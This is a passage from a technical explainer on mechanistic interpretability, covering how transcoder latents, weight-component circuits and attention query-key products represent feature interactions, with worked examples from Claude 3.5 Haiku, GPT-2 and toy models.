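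The swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. The inhibition results show that both routes matter, but they are weaker evidence that both are necessary, because the researchers inhibited each group by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original activations. For example, either input is enough to activate the latent with threshold 2 in the table. Reversing the sign of A's activation changes the sum to −3 + 4 = 1, and reversing B's changes it to 3 − 4 = −1. Both sums are below the threshold, so the latent switches off and looks like an AND. Setting the groups to zero, first separately and then together, would distinguish a latent that needs both inputs from one that needs only either.

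A model can also behave as if it had computed an AND without any latent that represents one. In *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% probability). The words "plays" and "sport" activate latents that raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Latents for Michael Jordan raise the score of basketball by another route. Basketball gets the highest total because both sets of latents raise its score. These contributions are simply added, and the scores of different tokens affect one another only in the final softmax. Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern when their small model completed "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The direct, attention and MLP paths each gave their highest score to a different wrong token, but "E" was the only continuation that all three scored fairly highly.

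### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test case because researchers can measure a latent's activation on every possible input. *Circuit Tracing* ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each latent's activation as a grid, which completely describes the latent's behaviour on these prompts.

On "calc: 36+59=", the graph has separate routes for the size of the answer and for its last digit. Some latents detect an addition of roughly 36 and roughly 60 and feed a latent for sums near 92. Others detect a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and feed latents for sums ending in 5. Together, these routes favor 95. The paper calls the latents that detect particular input combinations lookup-table latents, since each works like one cell of an addition table.

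Such latents follow from the way a threshold works. Suppose a latent reads the two numbers directly, so that its pre-activation is h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y), with one contribution from each number. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the latent is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is more than twice the threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed the threshold, so the latent is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. No latent of this kind can detect all sums equal to 5 and nothing else. *Circuit Tracing* calls this the parallelogram constraint. It is another way of saying that the pre-activation's mixed difference is zero.

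A transcoder latent can detect one combination of inputs by applying a threshold to their sum. If a "first number ends in 6" latent and a "second number ends in 9" latent each contribute 1, a threshold of 1.5 makes the receiving latent activate only when both are active. A later latent for "ends in 5" can sum the outputs of the latents for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. Haiku's latents are connected in this way. The original model's neurons also apply a nonlinear function to a sum, so they are under the same constraint, and the intermediate step need not be an artefact of the transcoder.

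However, the constraint only applies when each number contributes separately. Lindsey and colleagues describe the latent for 6 and 9 as responding to the two digits in either order. If each digit contributed separately, a latent active on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would also be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. If the latent is inactive on both of those sums, it must depend on an earlier nonlinear step, possibly in other latents or in the attention pattern.

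Interventions mostly confirmed that the routes are separate. Suppressing the latents for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size of the sum mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 in 98 is what the last digit would be if the model had added 9 to itself. But suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 would have ended in 2, so *Circuit Tracing* warns against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the lookup-table latents spread the answer over a range of about 5.

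The same lookup-table latent is also active outside sums written with a plus sign. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, and its last digit comes from 6 + 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The latent evidently represents a combination of digits that the model uses in different contexts, not just a memorised response to "36+59".

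### When the rule is a product

Representing one combination per latent works well for an AND of two features that are either present or absent. It is much less economical for a smooth rule such as multiplication. Threshold units can compute a product of whole numbers exactly:

ab = Σ ReLU(a + b − k) − Σ ReLU(a − k) − Σ ReLU(b − k), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

For a = 2 and b = 3, the first sum is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, the second is 1 and the third is 2 + 1 = 3, which gives 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. For digits from 0 to 9, this takes 33 units, 27 of which are active when the model computes 6 × 9. A lookup table needs 81 units, one for each pair of nonzero digits, but only one is active at a time. Transcoder training penalizes activity, so it favors the table, even though the table needs more latents and obscures the single rule that all its cells follow. An attribution graph for 6 × 9 would then contain a "6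 and 9" latent that writes 54, but nothing would connect it to the latent for 6 × 8.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues accept that describing Anthropic's addition circuit as a lookup table is accurate in a sense, but argue that this description misses structure in the model. Other research suggests that transformers arrange numbers geometrically so that simple transformations can perform arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues also expect that a transcoder large enough to capture all of a model's computation would need an "astronomical number of features", and they propose replacing the transcoder's latents with sparsely active linear maps.

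Latents can split in ordinary language too. *Circuit Tracing* describes twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single latent was active on all twelve, and latents became more specific as the transcoder grew. Each latent may represent "say 'during'" together with a particular kind of context. If so, the model's computation may really depend on these contexts, or the transcoder may have split one general rule into many conjunctions. The texts on which each latent fires would look much the same either way.

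### Latents that could have been active

A graph for one prompt usually includes only the latents active on that prompt, so it omits those that other latents have switched off, although their absence can determine the answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" latents that receive positive input on any question to the assistant and are inhibited by latents for familiar people and known answers. The rule is roughly "a question, and no known answer". For a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are weaker or inactive, so an ordinary graph for the answer "basketball" wouldn't show why the model did not apologise.

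Comparing the two prompts, and including latents active on either one, revealed this circuit. Activating the "known answer" latents on the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, such as chess. Activating "unknown name" latents on the Jordan prompt was not enough to produce a refusal, so the circuit is incomplete. *Circuit Tracing* suggests a way to look for relevant inactive latents without a second prompt, which is to remove active latents and check which inactive ones switch on. The original graph doesn't show these latents, and there are tens of millions of candidates.

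The edges between active latents don't show which inputs are jointly necessary. In a medical example, the prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests. Haiku's latents for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, become active although the prompt never uses the word. The pregnancy latents contribute most to them, followed by the latents for blood pressure. This ranking alone doesn't show whether normal blood pressure would have switched the preeclampsia latents off or only weakened them slightly.

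Error nodes hide interactions more completely because they receive no edges. A conjunction that the transcoder failed to learn therefore enters the graph as a constant with no visible cause. On one prompt that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and *Circuit Tracing* could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

### Conjunctions that the model doesn't contain

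A transcoder can also learn a conjunction that is absent from the original layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each input affects only its own output, so the layer contains no interactions between inputs. In the training data, each input is usually either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the correct latents almost exactly, with one for each input's positive values and one for its negative values.

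Olah then repeated one point, p, in the data. This point has the value 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional latent that detects p and outputs p. Olah calls this latent a datapoint feature. The latents for the first three inputs also changed direction, so they were no longer active on p.

Suppose the additional latent is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds its activation to each of the first three outputs. On p, its activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the three outputs are each 1, which is correct. The transcoder needs one active latent here instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If x₁ is 0 and the other two inputs remain 1, the additional latent switches off and other latents have to produce the second and third outputs, even though x₁ has no effect on those outputs in the original layer. An attribution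 graph for p would show three inputs feeding one latent, which looks like an ordinary three-way AND.

Datapoint features form only if the data contain repetition and the training rewards sparsity. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward, and found that their product determined whether the feature appeared. Real training text contains many repeated phrases, and transcoder training always rewards sparsity. But language models memorise some of these phrases, and a latent for the whole phrase would then be correct. The toy model shows that a transcoder's good imitation of a model on the training data doesn't establish whether the model itself memorised the phrase. It doesn't show how often transcoders of language models contain conjunctions that the models don't compute.

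The proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. At p, the absolute-value layer has a slope of 1 from each of the first three inputs to its own output, and slopes of 0 between different ones. The additional latent in the numerical example has a slope of 1 from each of the three inputs to each of the three outputs, so six slopes are wrong even though all three outputs are right. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

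‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating all the slopes of a large layer would take a lot of compute. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. With this penalty added, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the latents for the three repeated inputs were still slightly rotated.

Olah describes the note as very preliminary and gives two reasons for caution about the remedy. A transcoder could learn to adjust its slopes with latents that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because a feature spread over several neurons gives the original layer small slopes that belong to other features sharing those neurons. But the problem with slopes also occurs outside the toy model. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders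 with those of the MLPs they replaced in the 18-layer language model, and the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. Transcoders are also limited by their structure, since one with n active latents can respond to small changes in at most n independent directions.

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to change the order of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. A cross-layer transcoder can replace a circuit of several successive steps in this model with a sum of one-step circuits that has the same output. *Circuit Tracing* gives a possible example from a language model, on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. In transcoders trained separately for each layer, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder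 had no such chain. If the original model has this chain, the shorter circuit is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

### Interference in virtual weights

Large virtual weights that aren't useful on real text are a form of interference, which arises because many features share a limited number of dimensions. In the one-layer model of Turner and colleagues, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. But the full set has about 331 million weights, and almost half of those in a random sample were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter would leave far too many to read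 one by one. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in virtual weights between the components of a parameter decomposition.

### The case for threshold latents

Despite these problems, a latent that represents a conjunction is useful in practice because it is a single object with a measurable activation. Researchers can name it, look for it in other texts and replace it with another. The change from 1995 to 1998 came from this kind of replacement. If the same "6 and 9" rule were spread over many neurons, a researcher would have to find the right combination of neurons before attempting the experiment.

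A latent's label can still be wrong. Anthropic's researchers first labelled one "6 plus 9" latent as representing sums ending in 5, because a 5 followed its activations in the texts they examined. They corrected the label using the grid of all additions. Most concepts have no such grid, and in *Circuit Tracing* the researchers expect labelling to be much harder for, say, the many kinds of refusal.

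Some intervention results test a graph better than others. The usual procedure fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so within that range an edge's predicted effect on the next latent follows from the weights and is almost certain to appear. Later effects on other latents and on the model's answer are a real test. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. One layer after a disturbance, the replacement model's response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original model's, and the two diverged further in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

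The most direct test for a conjunction compares all four combinations of inputs. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either substance alone. A fourth prompt could ask for an advertisement for a harmless cleaner. Recording the same latent's activation on all four prompts would give its mixed difference without steering, and would let the original model's attention patterns change between prompts.

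## Do circuits drawn from weight components escape linear attribution?

Circuits drawn from weight components only partly escape linear attribution. VPD leaves the original model's neurons and attention in place, so the decomposition preserves the interactions the model computes. But Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the edges of their circuits with a version of gradient times activation, which is a linear attribution. Interactions can affect which nodes they choose, because that choice depends on what happens when many subcomponents are missing at once.

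### The edge formula

Each node in one of these graphs is a subcomponent at one token position. Its activation is a = V · x, the reading of the input along its read direction. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = (∂a_t / ∂a_s)* × a_s × g_s

The derivative is the rate at which the target's activation changes with the source's. The asterisk means the gradient stops at every other subcomponent, which leaves only the source's direct effect. The last factor is the source's causal importance, which removes sources that are unnecessary on this prompt. It multiplies all of a source's outgoing edges equally, so it doesn't show which other sources a given target depends on.

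Because the gradient stops at other subcomponents, an edge crosses at most one layer of neurons or one attention step. Edges into up-projection, query, key and value subcomponents cross neither. Apart from the normalisation of the stream, they are the same kind of product as in a transcoder graph: the source's activation times the dot product of its write direction with the target's read direction. The trouble is in the edges into down-projection and attention-output subcomponents. For an up-projection subcomponent c and a down-projection subcomponent d in the same MLP, the formula becomes

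edge(c → d) = a_c g_c × sum over neurons k of V_dk σ′(h_k) U_kc

where h_k is the total input to neuron k and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The other up-projection subcomponents affect this edge only through the slopes, and the sum over neurons then merges the slopes into one number.

Suppose A and B each have an edge of 1 to d, and a third subcomponent C has an edge of −1. If a single ReLU neuron receives all three contributions, d's activation is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and A and B combine through the earlier AND function. If each subcomponent has its own neuron, d's activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and A and B simply add. In a transcoder graph, the edges and the target's threshold would determine which rule applies. In the subcomponent graph, the edges and the target's activation are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the neurons.

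With smoother activation functions, the edges don't add up to the target's activation. A GELU neuron with a total input of 1 outputs 0.84, but its slope there is 1.08, so the contributions through it sum to 1.08. At an input of about −0.75, the slope is zero, so every edge through the neuron is zero too, although the neuron outputs −0.17.

Bushnaq and colleagues also average their edges over a dataset to summarise how two subcomponents usually relate. If an edge's slope is 2 in one context and 0 in another, that difference is a sign that something else in the context controls the connection, but averaging reduces the two slopes to a single value in between.

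### Saturation

Gradient-based attribution is least accurate where a function has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times activation would make this feature look nearly irrelevant.

Attention has the same problem, because a softmax turns its scores into weights that sum to one. If a head gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.9975. The slope of this weight with respect to the score is 0.0025, so gradient times score gives an estimated effect of 0.015. Setting the score to 0 would lower the weight to 0.5, a drop more than thirty times the estimate. *AtP* (2024) found many such false negatives among queries and keys in language models. It recomputes the softmax after changing a query or key, and uses the gradient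 only for the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues cite the problem, but their edge formula doesn't include this correction.

A softmax can hide an effect without being saturated. If z is an output score, s_j is the attention weight on token j, and G_j is the slope of z with respect to that weight, then the slope with respect to the attention score before the softmax is

s_j × sum over k of s_k (G_j − G_k)

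When the attended tokens supply similar information, the differences in the bracket are close to zero and so is the slope, even if the head as a whole matters a lot. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. It resembles the OR function, in which either input alone is enough.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies gradient estimates of a part's total effect on the output and traces most of their error to how later layers respond. An edge between two subcomponents excludes later layers by design, so it should avoid this error. But a reader who follows a chain of edges to the model's answer is again relying on the later layers to respond linearly.

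Methods other than VPD also use linear edges. Cao and colleagues built circuits from weight components in GPT-2 small. They scored each connection by taking the earlier component's average contribution on tokens where the later one is active, and multiplying it by the dot product of the earlier component's write direction and the later component's read direction. In one MLP, a component active on names such as NBC, ABC and Fox connects most strongly to a component for news in general. Because the score gives each pair of components a single number, it can't show whether the news component needs some other input along with the broadcaster's name.

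### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph, which records how strongly each part influenced each later part, from a computational graph, from which one could calculate the model's output. Their circuits are attribution graphs, so someone who had only the nodes and edges could not calculate the output, even on the prompt that the graph describes. They call their explanations incomplete for this reason.

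The missing functions are the model's own neurons and attention heads, but we lack a short description of how they combine the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues have a rough measure of which subcomponents share neurons, and it gives them some hope that the real dependencies are simpler than one would expect from the number of neurons.

A transcoder graph is closer to a computational graph, but it describes a replacement model instead of the original. Its edges are exact for each latent's pre-activation, but only in that replacement model with its corrections for one prompt. Edges between weight components approximate the original model, and they include the effects of queries and keys, which a frozen attention pattern leaves out. Neither kind of edge is simply more accurate, because a transcoder edge can be exact yet describe a step that is absent from the original model, and an edge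 between weight components can badly underestimate a real effect.

### Choosing the nodes

Even a simple prompt has hundreds of causally important subcomponents, many of which have nothing to do with the prediction under study. To find the relevant ones, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the weights and learn new causal importances for a single prompt and a single predicted token. Only subcomponents that were already important on the prompt are eligible. The loss has two parts: the negative log probability of the chosen token, and a penalty on the importances that pushes as many as possible to zero. As in VPD's own training, each optimisation step multiplies every subcomponent by a factor between its g and 1:

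m = g + (1 − g) r

where r lies between 0 and 1. Some runs draw r at random, and others use a short gradient search for the values that do the most damage. The subcomponents with g above zero at the end become the nodes.

For comparison, they also prune with r fixed at 0. This removes every subcomponent outside the graph, so the loss never measures what happens when only some of them are present.

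The difference matters only for some interactions. In the table, A and B are two subcomponents, and the numbers are scores that must not fall below 1. The last two columns list the smallest set that each procedure would keep if its optimisation worked perfectly.

| Relation | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Mixed difference | Kept with r = 0 | Kept with adversarial r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
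| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and B | A and B |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | A or B | A or B |
| B blocks harm from A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | B |
| A subtracts 1, B adds 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | none | B |

Both procedures keep the two inputs of an AND, which have no effect unless both are present. For an OR, they keep only one input, whereas gradient times activation would assign zero to each. The finished graph therefore does not show that the OR had a second input. Chen and colleagues, in their work on AND and OR gates, likewise show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of an AND gate and any one edge of an OR gate.

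The third row shows the interaction that adversarial masks add. With r = 0, the harmful A is always absent, so nothing needs to block it. The adversary can switch A back on, and then B has to stay to block it. But the fourth row has the same outcome without any interaction. A subcomponent's presence in the graph therefore shows that some combination of removals makes it matter, but not whether it interacts with the others or its effect just adds to theirs.

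The adversary is also limited to controlling the subcomponents that were already important on the prompt, while the rest get random values. Bushnaq and colleagues impose this restriction because an adversary attacking a single prompt could otherwise exploit noise in thousands of unimportant subcomponents. With the restriction, the search could easily miss an interaction that involves one of them.

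### "The princess lost her crown"

The first case study examines why the 67-million-parameter model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The second row below is for the same prompt with the graph pruned at r = 0, and the third is for "The prince lost his crown". The last three columns show the probability of the correct pronoun when the subcomponents outside the graph are absent, have random strengths, or have adversarial strengths.

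| Graph | Subcomponents | Original model | Absent | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", adversarial pruning | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", pruning with r = 0 | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", adversarial pruning | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Two paths in the graph of 150 have the largest edges into "her". The first starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP, and reaches the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. It seems to carry the information that the person is female. Its query and key subcomponents are active on almost every token, so the attention looks like general copying from the previous token. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the path's last subcomponent from the original model, the top prediction changed to "his". This single ablation shows that the subcomponent matters for the choice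 of pronoun.

The second path starts at "lost" and runs through verb subcomponents to a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP. This last subcomponent is important when an object pronoun is likely. One of the verb subcomponents is sensitive to context. In "I'd like to do something like this", its causal importance is 1 on the first "like" and 0 on the second. Some earlier step must combine the word with its surroundings to produce this difference, but the case study doesn't trace that step.

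The graph shows that both paths raise the score of "her". It would look the same whether the paths formed an AND of "female" and "pronoun expected" or their contributions simply added. Bushnaq and colleagues report no run that removes the second path, alone or together with the first, so whether the paths interact is unexamined.

The graph of six subcomponents consists of the main parts of these two paths. It even works on "The lady lost her crown", although the probability of "her" falls to 0.275 when the other subcomponents have random strengths. On the original prompt, adversarial masks reduce the probability almost to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six are enough to produce the answer but fail to suppress other paths to different answers. If "suppress" means that some of the other 144 subcomponents block those paths, this is the interaction in the third row of the earlier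 table. Those subcomponents could also outweigh the competing paths, as in the fourth row. The collapse under adversarial masks doesn't distinguish the two, so an interaction is at most inferred.

The high probabilities in the table have a simpler cause. The loss rewards any increase in the chosen token's probability, so pruning can discard whatever supports other words. The resulting graph can explain what favors "her" but not why the model gives it a probability of only 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues mention an alternative loss that would match all the model's probabilities at that position.

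For "The prince lost his crown", 95 of the 150 subcomponents from the first graph reappear at the same positions, but those that carry femaleness do not. Pruning with r = 0 again leaves six subcomponents, and those on the path from "prince" are active in contexts about women as well as men. When the model runs on the princess prompt with only these six, it predicts "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to "his" unless something contradicts it.

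Addition can produce the "unless" behaviour without any interaction. Suppose "his" always has a score of 2, and "her" has a score of 0 that rises to 3 when the femaleness path is active. The model then predicts "his" by default and "her" for a princess. The suggestion also rests on a six-part graph of the kind that failed under adversarial masks on the other prompt.

### Closing an angle bracket

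The second case study uses the prompt "< u , v >". After "v" the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, and the adversarially pruned graph for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. The two largest edges into the answer come from down-projection subcomponents in the third and fourth layers. Bushnaq and colleagues removed these two subcomponents from the original model separately and then together, so this is the only example in the two case studies with all four values of a mixed difference. The log-odds in the table are ln(p / (1 − p)), calculated from the published probabilities.

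| Removed | Probability of ">" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| Fourth-layer subcomponent | 0.158 | −1.67 |
| Third-layer subcomponent | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |
| Mixed difference | 0.19 | −0.03 |

The two removals have a clear positive interaction in probabilities (0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = 0.192) but almost none in log-odds. The single removals lower the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.32, a total of 3.18, and the joint removal lowers them by 3.22. Log-odds are the more natural scale for testing whether two parts add up inside the network, because separate additions to the score of ">" would add on this scale if the other scores stayed the same. The interaction in probabilities may therefore come entirely from the final softmax. However, the other scores did change somewhat, since the model moved probability to other delimiters such as ")", so the close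 match in log-odds is weaker evidence that the two parts add up.

A mixed difference near zero doesn't mean that the two subcomponents work independently. The graph contains strong edges from the third-layer subcomponent to the up-projection subcomponents that feed the fourth-layer one. If the third-layer subcomponent acted only through this chain, removing both would do no more damage than removing the fourth-layer one alone. The measured joint effect is much larger, so the third-layer subcomponent must also act by another route. The edges into ">" suggest a direct route, but the four numbers don't show how much of its effect passes through the fourth layer's neurons, or whether opposite interactions cancel in those neurons.

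Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through attention. In the second layer, some of this attention again goes to preceding tokens and some to formatting boundaries. Removing the graph's attention-output subcomponents in this layer from the original model, at the position of "v", reduces the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. The effect of the same removal within the graph depends on the masks. The probability falls to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but stays near 1.000 when all subcomponents outside the graph are absent, as though the second layer's attention were irrelevant.

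Removing the corresponding subcomponents in the third layer leaves ">" with a probability of 0.02. The model still predicts a bracket of some kind, and the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279. In the fourth layer, removing all the corresponding subcomponents except one that acts as a general bias lowers the probability of ">" only to 0.498.

Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the second and third layers partly work in series. They propose that the second layer's attention carries the information that a bracket is open to the position of "v", which triggers a third-layer query for an opening delimiter. They base this on gradient edges into the query subcomponents and on the labels of the subcomponents involved. The large effects of the two single ablations fit this account, but they would also fit two layers that each add a large amount to the score.

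Removing both layers' contributions would help separate these explanations. The probability of ">" would fall to about 0.0003 if their effects on the log-odds added, but would stay near 0.02 if the second layer acted only through the third. The result could still be hard to interpret, because without the second layer's contribution the model's top prediction is the end of the document, which suggests that the removal damages much more than bracket matching. A more specific test would remove only what the second layer adds to the third layer's queries.

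The model also predicts ">" directly after "u", with a probability of 0.119, but not after the comma. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognises an unfinished expression. The rule would be "an open bracket, and no comma just before", which is an interaction between two features of the text. They drew graphs for the predictions after "u" and "v", where ">" is the expected answer, but not for the prediction after the comma, where something suppresses it.

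## How are products of features in attention taken apart?

Attention combines features on different tokens by multiplying them. For the current token, an attention head computes a score for each token up to and including that one. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, then copies information from each token in proportion to its weight. Each score is the product of a query, computed from the current token, and a key, computed from the token being scored. The score therefore splits exactly into products of latents, or into products of weight components. The attention weights don't, because each weight depends on all the scores.

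### A query times a key

Let x be the stream vector of the current token and y that of an earlier one. The head computes

query = W_Q x

key = W_K y

score = query · key = xᵀ W_QK y, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Models usually divide the score by a constant, which we ignore here. If x contains feature A with strength a, and y contains feature B with strength b, the two contribute a × b × w to the score, where w depends only on W_QK and the directions of the two features. With a = 2, b = 3 and w = 0.5, the contribution is 3, and it is zero if either feature is absent. The mixed difference of A and B is therefore 3, whatever else the two tokens contain. The mixed second derivative is w at every input, so we can read this interaction from the weights. An interaction produced by a ReLU depends on where the threshold lies.

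Products can also express a match, which a single threshold on a sum cannot. Suppose each of two tokens carries one of two names, and a head should give a score of 1 when the names match and 0 when they differ. The scores for the two matching pairs sum to 2, and those for the two mismatched pairs sum to 0. If the score were a sum of separate contributions from the two tokens, these totals would have to be equal, which is the parallelogram constraint from the addition example. A head can produce the required scores with two dimensions, one for each name.

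Two features on the same earlier token don't multiply each other. For a given query, the score is linear in y, so their contributions add. (The exception is a token that attends to itself, where x and y are the same vector.)

### What a frozen pattern leaves out

Transcoder circuits freeze the attention pattern, so their graphs contain nothing about how a head chose the tokens it copies from.

*Circuit Tracing* illustrates the loss with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from latents on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". It doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because the preceding word, "Aunt", matches the current word. Researchers had explained this mechanism, called induction, in small models years earlier. The graph for a multiple-choice question similarly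 attributes the answer "B" to latents on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model found the correct option. *Circuit Tracing* calls the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

A feature that only affects where a head attends gets no edge. In the graph for a prompt that abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence. According to the paper, the word probably acts mainly through the attention patterns.

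### Pairs of latents

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored this information by expanding the score. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, so that each stream vector is a sum of latents' decoder vectors plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms that contain a bias or an error

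where a_i and b_j are the activations of latents on the query and key tokens, and d_i and d_j are their decoder vectors. The terms add up to the score exactly in a standard attention layer. Sorting them by size gives a list of the pairs of latents that contributed most.

On the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer have two important terms. The first multiplies "correct answer" latents on the key side by the query's bias. Because the bias is always present, this term is a separate effect of "correct answer" and gives the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. The second multiplies the same latents by query latents for an upcoming multiple-choice answer, an interaction that strengthens the tendency in that context. Steering the "correct answer" latents on the different options supported this account, but error nodes hid most of what had activated those latents.

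In the clearest example of a match, Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if "yellow" becomes "red". One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they don't. The product of the "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score in the first set and lowers it in the second, and the product of the "red" and "banana" features does the reverse. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

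When the researchers strengthened a "red" latent and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted between the two sets and the answer changed to "No". This confirms that the colour affects the heads, but the fruit was always a banana. Repeating the test with a strawberry would show whether the effect reverses, as it should if the heads detect a match between colour and fruit. There is some evidence that the heads are more general, since they also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

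One attention score can also contain several independent matches. In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the query latent for "Mary" combines with a key latent for "token after 'Mary'", and latents for names of aunts and uncles combine with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs are weak. A single product of one query reading and one key reading could not produce this pattern, because it would make the cross terms large too.

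The interventions also revealed interactions between heads. To stop the model repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to remove the "name of aunt or uncle" latents from the keys of 3% to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that later heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen. If so, these heads have the same OR relation as the name heads in GPT-2.

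### The price of the expansion

The number of pairs is the product of the lengths of the two lists, so a hundred active latents on each token give 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. One edge in an attribution graph may also pass through dozens of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate each head's share of an edge. This becomes difficult when latents lie several layers apart, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. Autoencoders at every layer avoid this problem by limiting each edge to one attention layer, but the edges must then pass through the model's own MLP neurons and lose the linearity that transcoders provide.

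Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model by continuing its training with a penalty on attention connections until almost all of them were exactly zero. GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its connections, while its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Fewer heads then carry each edge, but the resulting circuits belong to the retrained model and may not match those of the original. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses no autoencoders. Its method searches for small subspaces in which related query and key features align.

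A list of pairs for one example also doesn't give a general rule. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Haiku that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The pairs of latents suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested all these years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

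### Pairs of subcomponents

VPD splits W_Q and W_K into subcomponents, so it splits their product into pairs. Leaving the small remainder aside, the score at distance τ between the two tokens is

score = Σ_c Σ_c′ (V_c · x) (U_c · R_τ U_c′) (V_c′ · y)

where c runs over query subcomponents and c′ over key subcomponents. The outer brackets are the readings from the two tokens. The middle bracket couples the two write directions, and R_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance. Each subcomponent has one read direction but a separate part of its write direction for each head, so the same two readings can have different effects in different heads.

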